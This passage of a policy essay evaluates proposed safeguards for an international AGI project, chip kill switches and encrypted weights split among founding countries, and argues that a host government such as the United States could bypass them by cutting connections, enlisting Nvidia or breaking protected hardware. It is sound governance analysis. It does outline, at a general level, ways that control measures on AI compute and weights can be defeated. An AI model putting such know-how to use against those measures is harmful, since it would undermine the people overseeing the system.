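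In ordinary times, the United States would usually have good reason to accept a vote it disliked, because breaking the rules would lose it money, researchers and trust. But the vote would be weakest when AGI was close, because sole control would then be worth the most and the United States might soon no longer need its allies' help. Lippmann's point about the veto also applies here, since a voting rule can settle disputes among countries that want to stay together but can't restrain a country that is ready to leave and take the machines.

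### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill proposes making the machines and the model useless to a country that seizes them. The kill switches that protect the chips could work against a sudden takeover, but a host country would have months to examine the hardware and try to bypass them. If the host were the United States, it could also order Nvidia to help. Nobody has shown that kill switches would hold against a government that has the chips and their designer's help.

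How the chips are switched off also matters. If they stopped only on command, the host could block the command by cutting the data centre's outside connections. Chips that needed regular permission to keep working, as in Bostrom's version, would stop if the host cut those connections. But a network failure or cyberattack could also stop them, and each additional government able to shut down the project would give hackers another target.

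MacAskill proposes dividing the encrypted weights among the founders, but only "if technically feasible", so that no country could run or copy the model by itself. Encryption works well while the model is in storage, but computing on encrypted data is far too slow for a frontier model, so the weights would have to be decrypted inside specially protected hardware to run it. Researchers with physical access have repeatedly broken such protections, and a host government would have more time and money than they did. Training is harder to protect than storage, because the weights change constantly and engineers need to inspect them.

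The consortium would need both the kill switches and the divided weights. The United States could move the weights to a private data centre if only the chips were locked, or train a new model on the consortium's chips if only the weights were. Even with both safeguards, it would keep the engineers who knew how to train a new model. Congress was able to cut Britain out of atomic cooperation in 1946 without seizing a British laboratory because most of the project was already in the United States.

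These safeguards might still be worth having. Even a lock that held for three months could give the other founders time to stop supplying chips, warn the public and negotiate. The extra time would help most if they had working data centres and copies of the research in their own countries. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a dedicated project to develop ways of verifying international agreements, and the same team could test the locks. Before paying for the large data centres, the founders could have American engineers spend several months trying to defeat the locks with Nvidia's help, and go ahead only if the engineers failed.
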